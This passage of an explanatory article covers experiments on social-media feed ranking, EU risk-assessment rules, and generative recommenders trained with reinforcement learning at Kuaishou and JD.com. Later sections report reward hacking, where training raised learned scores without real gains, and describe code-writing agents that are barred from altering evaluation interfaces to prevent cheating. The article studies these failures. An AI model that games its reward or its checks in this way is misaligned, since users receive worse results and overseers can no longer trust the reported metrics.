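Facebook changed its ranking during the experiment. After the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the 2023 paper did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) found in a separate Meta dataset that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. They argue that readers of the 2023 paper may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's normal ranking filters out misinformation better than a chronological feed.

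A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or 59.1% as much. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's amount by 24% throughout, the ranked feed would normally have had 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, as much as the chronological one. Normal ranking would then still reduce untrustworthy content by about 22%, roughly half the reported figure.

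The true correction could be larger or smaller. The measures covered only the second half of the experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The dispute matters less for the null results on attitudes, although those results also come from a comparison with an unusually cautious ranking.

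Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original team stood by its main conclusions. The team said its results applied to the algorithm in use at the time, as it had noted in the paper. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to block the findings.

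### Turning the ranking on and off

On X, users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. They paid each person to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

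| Change, in standard deviations | Turning the ranking on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | No clear change |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | No clear change |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No clear change | No clear change |

Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. The ranked feed showed fewer posts from news organisations (11%, compared with 27%) and more from political activists (27%, compared with 22%). Some users began following the conservative activists they saw there. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from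 conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

This is a feedback loop in a randomised experiment on a real platform. The ranking introduced people to accounts, and following those accounts changed what they would see later, even with the ranking off. The results therefore combine the algorithm's effect with users' choices. They also suggest why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in attitudes. Its participants had used ranked feeds before, and turning the ranking off would not undo their existing follows.

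Turning the ranking on may also have had a different effect from turning it off because people who had chosen a chronological feed react differently to a ranked one than other users do. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out unrecorded ones such as a desire for control. This group also had only 1,206 people, and the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents.

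Whether a move towards conservative opinions is good or bad depends on one's politics, so the result does not by itself show that X's metric was gamed. It does show an effect that an engagement test would leave out, because X's engineers would have seen people using the site more but not the change in their views.

### Bots that watched like real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from the user's choices. They took histories of 120 videos from real Americans' browsing in 2021 and 2022. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of a history, which gave YouTube the same information about each of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others took the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random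 one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

user's preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, 93 of them chosen from a small group of users who watched mostly far-right news. Under all three rules, the recommendations were more moderate on average than what these people watched, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

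This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing these viewers further to the right at the time, but weaker evidence that earlier recommendations had not shaped their tastes. Suppose a viewer's next videos average 0.20 on the partisanship scale and the recommended ones average 0.15. The formula attributes the difference of 0.05 to her preference, and would do so even if years of recommendations had raised her average from 0.10 to 0.20. Her real history also includes videos that YouTube had recommended.

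The method thus measures the algorithm's current effect against viewers' existing tastes, which the algorithm may have helped form. The data also date from after YouTube reduced recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, so they do not show what the earlier system did. The researchers did not measure whether viewers were satisfied with what they watched.

### Removing hostile posts

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes thousands of posts at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead tested the effect of one kind of post, using a browser extension that rearranged X's feed as it loaded. *Science* published the results in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices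 and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

The experiment ran in summer 2024 and included 1,256 people who completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, some people saw fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more, and the researchers compared each group with its own control group:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
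|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in anger had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The two results for warmth are only just statistically significant, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. This uncertainty may be why a small increase in exposure seemed to affect warmth as much as a large reduction did.

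Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. But reposts fell from 0.74% to 0.46% of posts when people saw fewer hostile posts, and rose from 0.52% to 1.07% when they saw more. The experiment was too small to distinguish these changes from chance, so it does not establish that a platform could remove such posts without reducing engagement.

Piccardi and colleagues measured how people respond to a ranking change that the researchers chose, so their experiment does not show what X's own ranking does. Milli and colleagues found that X's ranking selects more hostile tweets. Together, the two studies suggest that engagement ranking makes people colder towards the other party. Yet Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when people turned X's ranking on for seven weeks. Perhaps the ranked feed added too few hostile posts to have an effect, or hostility between parties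 is harder to change over weeks than opinions about the news. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts overall got more than non-political ones.

### Five alternative rankings for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether such changes would last and what drawbacks they would have. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 desktop users to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Two alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one of the two also demoted toxic posts. Another added news from a range of reliable sources. The last two replaced some political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to interest supporters of both parties.

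Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Demoting toxic posts while promoting constructive ones had a clear effect, as did adding news. Promoting constructive posts alone did not have a clear effect, but the results don't reliably show a difference between that version and the one that also demoted toxic posts.

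Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. At least for these users, X's ranking was not maximising engagement, and a feed that reduced polarisation did better on the kind of measure the company itself uses. However, the extension recorded only desktop use, and people could have changed how much they used their phones.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. A feed can therefore improve relations between parties while users like it less. Similarly, ranking by stated preference can please users without reducing attacks on their opponents. The experiment showed no effect on well-being or on support for political violence. Fewer than half of the participants could have answered the final survey,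 which received 3,739 responses.

Stray and colleagues measured the effects of the new rankings on people who could still choose what to read and how long to stay. They expect the benefits would be larger if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because authors would then have a reason to write different posts. That is plausible given how publishers responded to Facebook in 2018, but nobody has tested it.

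### The platforms' reply

Platforms say people are worse off without ranking. Adam Mosseri, who announced Facebook's 2018 ranking change and now runs Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply. He said such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". Australia was consulting on a bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

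Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform. Constantin also argues that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, points out that a drop in engagement is bad for platforms but could be good for society.

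These replies address engagement but not satisfaction. If satisfaction falls sharply, Instagram's ranking is doing something its users value. Independent evidence partly supports this. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the 2020 experiment shows a chronological feed is a poor alternative, partly because people liked its content less. But 0.06 standard deviations is not a sharp drop, and Constantin's account of the briefing contains no satisfaction figures from Instagram.

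The loss of engagement may also vary. The 2020 participants cut their time by about a fifth, not a half. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed from retweet records and found that engagement fell on average but rose in about a third of the months. Even if people dislike a chronological feed, engagement ranking may not be the best alternative, since a platform can also rank by survey answers or demote hostile posts.

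### A duty to look before launch

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their own services if those services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must do this at least once a year, and also before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks, and must keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years.

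The article does not require an experiment, so a company can assess a risk with surveys, simulations, expert judgement or past data. The company also initially decides whether a new feature is important enough to need an assessment before launch. An overhaul like Facebook's in 2018 would probably need one. A small change to the weight of one reaction might not, even if many such changes together had a large effect. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures a company can take to reduce the risks it finds.

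Even with a good assessment before launch, it is hard to predict how authors will adapt or whom users will start to follow, so the yearly review matters as much as the initial assessment. Outsiders also need to know what changed and when, but Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms. They argue that laws such as the Digital Services Act, if regulators enforce them properly, could support independent audits.

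In January 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act for the largest platforms, opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of features based on its AI model Grok before deploying them. It also extended its existing investigation of X's recommender to cover the planned switch to a Grok-based system. Opening an investigation does not establish that X skipped the assessment.

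In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users' well-being. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission is right, these signs were in the kind of data platforms already collect to measure engagement.

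## 2023 to 2026: recommenders trained to please a learned scorer

Most of the recommenders described so far score a list of candidates and show the highest-scoring ones. A generative recommender instead generates the identifier of the item it recommends, much as a language model generates a sentence. Rajput and colleagues published an early example, TIGER, in 2023.

*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how its open-source version makes the identifiers. A text encoder turns a product's title and description into a vector, a long list of numbers. The system finds the closest of 256 reference vectors, records its index and subtracts that reference vector from the product's vector. It repeats this twice on the remainder, each time with a new set of reference vectors. The three indices form the product's identifier, and similar products often share the first one or two. The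 recommender reads the identifiers of items a user has chosen and predicts the identifier of the next item.

One such model can both retrieve and rank items. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes how Kuaishou's OneRec replaced the usual stages with a single model, at 10.6% of the running cost. By June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main short-video feeds.

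### Imitation, then reward

The model first learns by imitation, predicting the items in the log. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) points out that a model trained this way can only fit what the old recommender showed, so it cannot do much better than that system.

Kuaishou's engineers therefore added reinforcement learning. The model generates its own candidates, and a reward model, a learned scorer whose output training tries to maximise, rates them. OneRec's reward model, the P-Score, is a neural network that learned from past clicks, likes, comments and viewing times. For a sample of 1% of users, the recommender generates 512 videos each, and training compares every video's score with the rest of its group:

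advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four videos score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first video more likely and the last one less likely.

Exposure bias now affects the training objective as well as the test. The reward model was trained on responses to items that the old system showed, so it extrapolates when it scores other items. When a team uses the model only to compare two finished recommenders, an error in one item's score may barely affect the result. But reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it also finds the items that the model overrates.

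Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar items each have a true click rate of 10%, and the scorer's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring item will typically have an estimate of about 26%. A recommender trained on these estimates would choose that item over a familiar one with a true rate of 20%, and would get half as many clicks. Held-out clicks could not reveal the mistake, because the log contains no responses to the unfamiliar item.

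A second learned scorer may also fail to reveal gaming of the first. Kuaishou's engineers tracked OneRec's offline progress with the P-Score itself and with predictions from the company's existing ranking model. If both scorers were trained on similar logs, they may overrate the same items.

### When the scorer helps

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a generative recommender at the Chinese online shop JD.com could learn from a production ranker. The recommender generated a list of candidates for each user. The researchers then recorded the position of the item the user had actually chosen, in both the recommender's order and the ranker's.

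The ranker moved the chosen item up by an average of 0.48 places in lists of 50 candidates, but down by 0.28 places in lists of 128. Xu and colleagues suggest that longer lists contain more items unlike those the ranker learned from.

The ranker did better on hard cases, where the recommender had put the chosen item outside the top third of its 50-item list. In these cases it moved the item up by 11.4 places. Part of this gain comes from selecting cases in which the recommender did badly. The chosen item's average position was 30, so shuffling the list at random would also have moved it up by about 5 places.

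Xu and colleagues then kept only the hard cases in which the ranker put the chosen item in the top third and irrelevant items near the bottom. The average gain doubled to 23 places, but this selection guarantees a gain because it keeps only cases where the ranker did well and the recommender did not.

Their training method uses the ranker's scores only in such cases and imitation in the rest. The hit rate at 10 rose from 11.01% to a peak of 12.18% and was 11.63% at the end of training. This result is better evidence for using the ranker selectively than the comparison of positions is. The filter still checks the ranker against items in the log, so it can't be used to check whether the ranker is right about an item nobody has seen.

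Another JD.com team dropped the external scorer. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OxygenREC-v2* that a ranker scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so a recommender can raise its reward without making better recommendations. During training, their recommender receives data on whether the user clicked an item, put it in the basket or ordered it. The reward is the weighted share of identifier parts that match those of the item the user chose.

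A recommender cannot earn this reward by finding items that a ranker overrates. But the log records no choices of items the old system never showed, so recommending such an item earns at most partial credit for resembling something the user chose. Tang and colleagues avoid one effect of exposure bias, the scorer's unreliable guesses, but keep another, the preference for what the old system already recommended.

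### Reward hacking at Kuaishou

Reward hacking, a form of objective gaming, occurs when training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. OneRec's engineers reported a possible case in 2025. Their reward was the predicted chance that someone would watch a video. Generating training candidates with the current model instead of an earlier version raised that predicted chance by 5.61%, but the gain in time spent in the app over the old recommender rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%.

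The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking" caused by a poorly defined reward. This explanation is uncertain because the report does not give the share of recommended videos that people actually watched. If that share did not rise, the scorer was wrong and the offline gain did not carry over to live use. If it did rise, people watched more of the recommended videos without staying longer, which fits gaming better. Total watch time did improve, from 5.35% to 6.19% above the old system, which suggests that at least part of the gain was real.

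Both versions also reduced video views by more than 13%. Watch time, time in the app and video views all rose slightly when the engineers used the broader P-Score as the reward, compared with the same model without that reward.

In a clearer case, OneRec generated identifiers that belonged to no video. After reinforcement learning, fewer than half of its identifiers were valid. The engineers added a reward for valid ones, at first only for the five most probable of 128 outputs. Those five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When the engineers applied the reward to five randomly chosen outputs instead, overall validity reached 95%. They could detect this problem because identifiers are easy to check, but no similar check exists for whether a viewer was glad to have watched a video.

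Without output filtering, OneRec also showed more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's material. The engineers reduced the reward for such videos once their share passed a set limit. This cut exposure to the videos by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) called the reward model "susceptible to reward hacking" and tested an alternative based on what viewers did. A video counted as a success if its viewing time was high compared with other videos of similar length that the same person had watched, and as a failure if the viewer marked it as disliked. On the main app, the two rewards produced these changes relative to the first OneRec:

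| Reward used in training | Time in the app | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.269% | +6.6% | +15.5% |
| Viewing behaviour | +0.299% | +2.4% | +0.9% |

In this comparison, time in the app was similar and each reward favoured the actions it counted, so the results do not show that the reward model was hacked. YouTube's experience with padded videos suggests that viewing time is still a proxy for what people prefer, although the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says that behaviour reflects preferences directly.

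### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

In an academic study on public data, Kong and colleagues found a larger gap. They tried adding scores from SASRec, an older recommender that predicts a user's next item, to the reward. Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and they suggested reward hacking as the cause.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, tested a similar "collaborative" reward for their system, ReRe. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, cite ReRe as showing the same pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. Both teams chose a simpler reward for their final systems. It gives 1 for the item the user chose and 0 for any other, plus a penalty for wrong items to which the model assigned high probability. The two papers share several authors, so they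 are not fully independent evidence.

A falling hit rate on logged data does not by itself prove hacking, because a model that found good items the old system had never shown would also lose accuracy on that data.

The training method can also be at fault. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a fixed ranker as the reward and found that several common reinforcement learning methods collapsed during training. They blame updates that can grow without limit when training makes an item less likely. Their own method limits these updates and keeps some imitation in the objective to guard against reward hacking. Most of the collapses they analysed involved a sudden drop in the hit rate, which a team would notice.

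### Fewer items ranked first

Li and colleagues found a failure that barely showed in the hit rate. They worked offline with public Amazon reviews, including a Beauty dataset with 15,750 test users and 7,819 products. They first trained a small language model to imitate users' histories, then trained it on scores from a fixed copy of SASRec.

The hit rate at 10 fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843, a loss of about 13 hits among all the test users, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But the number of different products that the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. SASRec itself ranked 3,407 different products first when the researchers used it directly.

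To find the cause, they split each score into two parts:

score(u, i) = item mean(i) + remainder(u, i)

The item mean is product i's average score across many users' histories. The remainder is how far user u's score for the product differs from that average. Take two invented users and three products:

| | Shampoo | Lipstick | Beard oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Dana | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Score for Omar | 6 | 1 | 7 |
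| Item mean | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Remainder for Dana | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Remainder for Omar | 0 | −3 | +3 |

SASRec would recommend lipstick to Dana and beard oil to Omar. But a model that cannot yet tell them apart gets an average reward of 6 by recommending shampoo to both, and only 4 by recommending lipstick or beard oil to both. Training therefore pushes it towards shampoo. If the reward is the remainder alone, such a model gets an average of 0 whichever product it recommends, and it can do better only by learning how Dana and Omar differ. This plausibly explains the collapse, though the experiments do not establish each step.

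The researchers trained separate copies of the model on different rewards:

| Reward on the Beauty data | Hit rate at 10 | Different products ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 0.0851 | 1,317 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 |
| Full SASRec score | 0.0843 | 837 |
| Item mean only | 0.0318 | 32 |
| Remainder only | 0.0813 | 1,830 |
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 0.0876 | 1,659 |

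Random rewards hardly changed the recommendations, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the narrowing. Doubling the item mean's weight in the full score left 358 products ranked first. A common safeguard against reward hacking, a stronger penalty for moving away from the imitation model, made almost no difference. Together these results are strong evidence that the item mean contributed to the collapse, but they do not show how much.

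### Why the hit rate missed it

For more than nine in ten users, the top-ten list did not include the product they chose next, either before or after this training. Replacing one wrong product with another does not change the hit rate, even if every user gets the same replacement.

Gains on popular products can also hide losses on other products. Suppose 10 of 100 users next buy the same shampoo, and the other 90 each buy something different. One recommender picks the right product for four of the shampoo buyers and six of the others. Another recommends the shampoo to everyone. Both have a hit rate of 10%, but the second is wrong for all 90 users who buy something else.

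Li and colleagues found signs of this among users whose next product was of middling popularity. Across two datasets and two kinds of identifier, the hit rate for these users fell by 9% to 56%. On the Sports dataset, with the same kind of identifier as in the table, the number of products ranked first fell by 80%, from 840 to 169. The overall hit rate also fell by 12%, which was some warning. But with two larger language models on the Beauty data, the hit rate rose while the number of products ranked first fell by 23% to 41%, so a team that checked only accuracy would have preferred the narrower recommenders.

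### What subtracting the mean costs

On the Beauty data, subtracting the item mean reduced the hit rate from 0.0843 to 0.0813, or about 47 fewer hits. It slightly raised the hit rate in the other three combinations of dataset and identifier. Dividing the remainder by its typical size for each product increased variety further. On Sports, this raised the number of different products ranked first to 1,652 and the hit rate from 0.0418 to 0.0464. Imitation alone had a hit rate of 0.0473.

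Subtracting the average also removes information about quality. If an excellent sunscreen scores 9 for both Dana and Omar, its remainder is 0, and the corrected reward ranks it below lipstick for Dana. A product's average can be high because the old system promoted it or because nearly everyone likes it, and the average alone does not show which.

On the Beauty data, the exact-match reward gave a higher hit rate than the corrected score and nearly as much variety. On Sports, its hit rate was also higher, at 0.0495, but the model trained with it ranked only 788 different products first, less than half the 1,652 with the corrected score. Comparing hit rates favours the exact-match reward, because it trains the model to predict the logged choice, which is also what hit rate measures. Li and colleagues had no live users, so they could not tell whether people would have preferred the more varied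 recommendations.

### What the live tests measured

Learned scorers have improved live results. In a one-week test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, the generative model alone roughly matched the old recommender's time in the app but got 2% fewer likes. When the reward model chose among the generative model's outputs, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%. A seven-day retention measure rose by 0.05%, which Kuaishou considers significant.

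At JD.com, Xu and colleagues' selective method raised page views by 0.43%, and also raised click rate and time spent on products. Tang and colleagues' system raised sales by 2.8% to 6.8% over the company's previous generative recommender. None of these metrics measures whether people were happy with what they watched or bought, and a one-week test would miss most of the slow effects that Google and Facebook found.

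Kuaishou did measure one effect on the supply of videos. The main results for OneRec-V2 cover viewing, retention and interactions, but in a further test Kuaishou also tracked "cold-start" videos, which are new to the platform. When the new model handled all requests from 1% of users, views of these videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the Lite version, while comments rose by 29% and 17%. The report calls the effect on new videos "a critical challenge".

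A creator who loses 44.7% of the views from 1% of users loses less than half a percent overall. If everyone had the new model, the creator could lose nearly half the early views and might stop posting, a response the test could not measure. Fewer views would also mean less data on new videos in the next log. This resembles the narrowing that Li and colleagues found, but the cause may differ, because the deployed OneRec-V2 had learned from viewing behaviour instead of a reward model.

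### Agents that search for higher scores

Language-model agents also put pressure on offline metrics. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that rewrites a recommender's code. An algorithm picks a type of change, such as a new loss function, based on what has worked before. A language model then writes the code, and the system trains the new version and keeps it only if the score improves on validation data, a held-out part of the log. For predicting a user's next item, that score is the hit rate at 10.

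To prevent cheating and overfitting, the researchers bar the agents from changing the evaluation interface and withhold the final test data, which they use once, after the search. But the test data come from the same log, so they share its exposure bias. The larger language models in Li and colleagues' study would also have met the rule for keeping changes, because their hit rate rose as their recommendations narrowed. If Netflix's engineers were right that stronger models fit a wrong objective more closely, an efficient search for better models could make the problem worse.

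In a seven-day test on 10% of traffic in a short-video advertising system, a design produced by an agent raised a measure of value to advertisers by 2.084%, revenue by 0.534% and ad exposure by 0.559%. The design therefore improved results in live use as well as offline. But none of these three metrics measures whether viewers were better off, and Bing's faulty search results also raised revenue in a short test.
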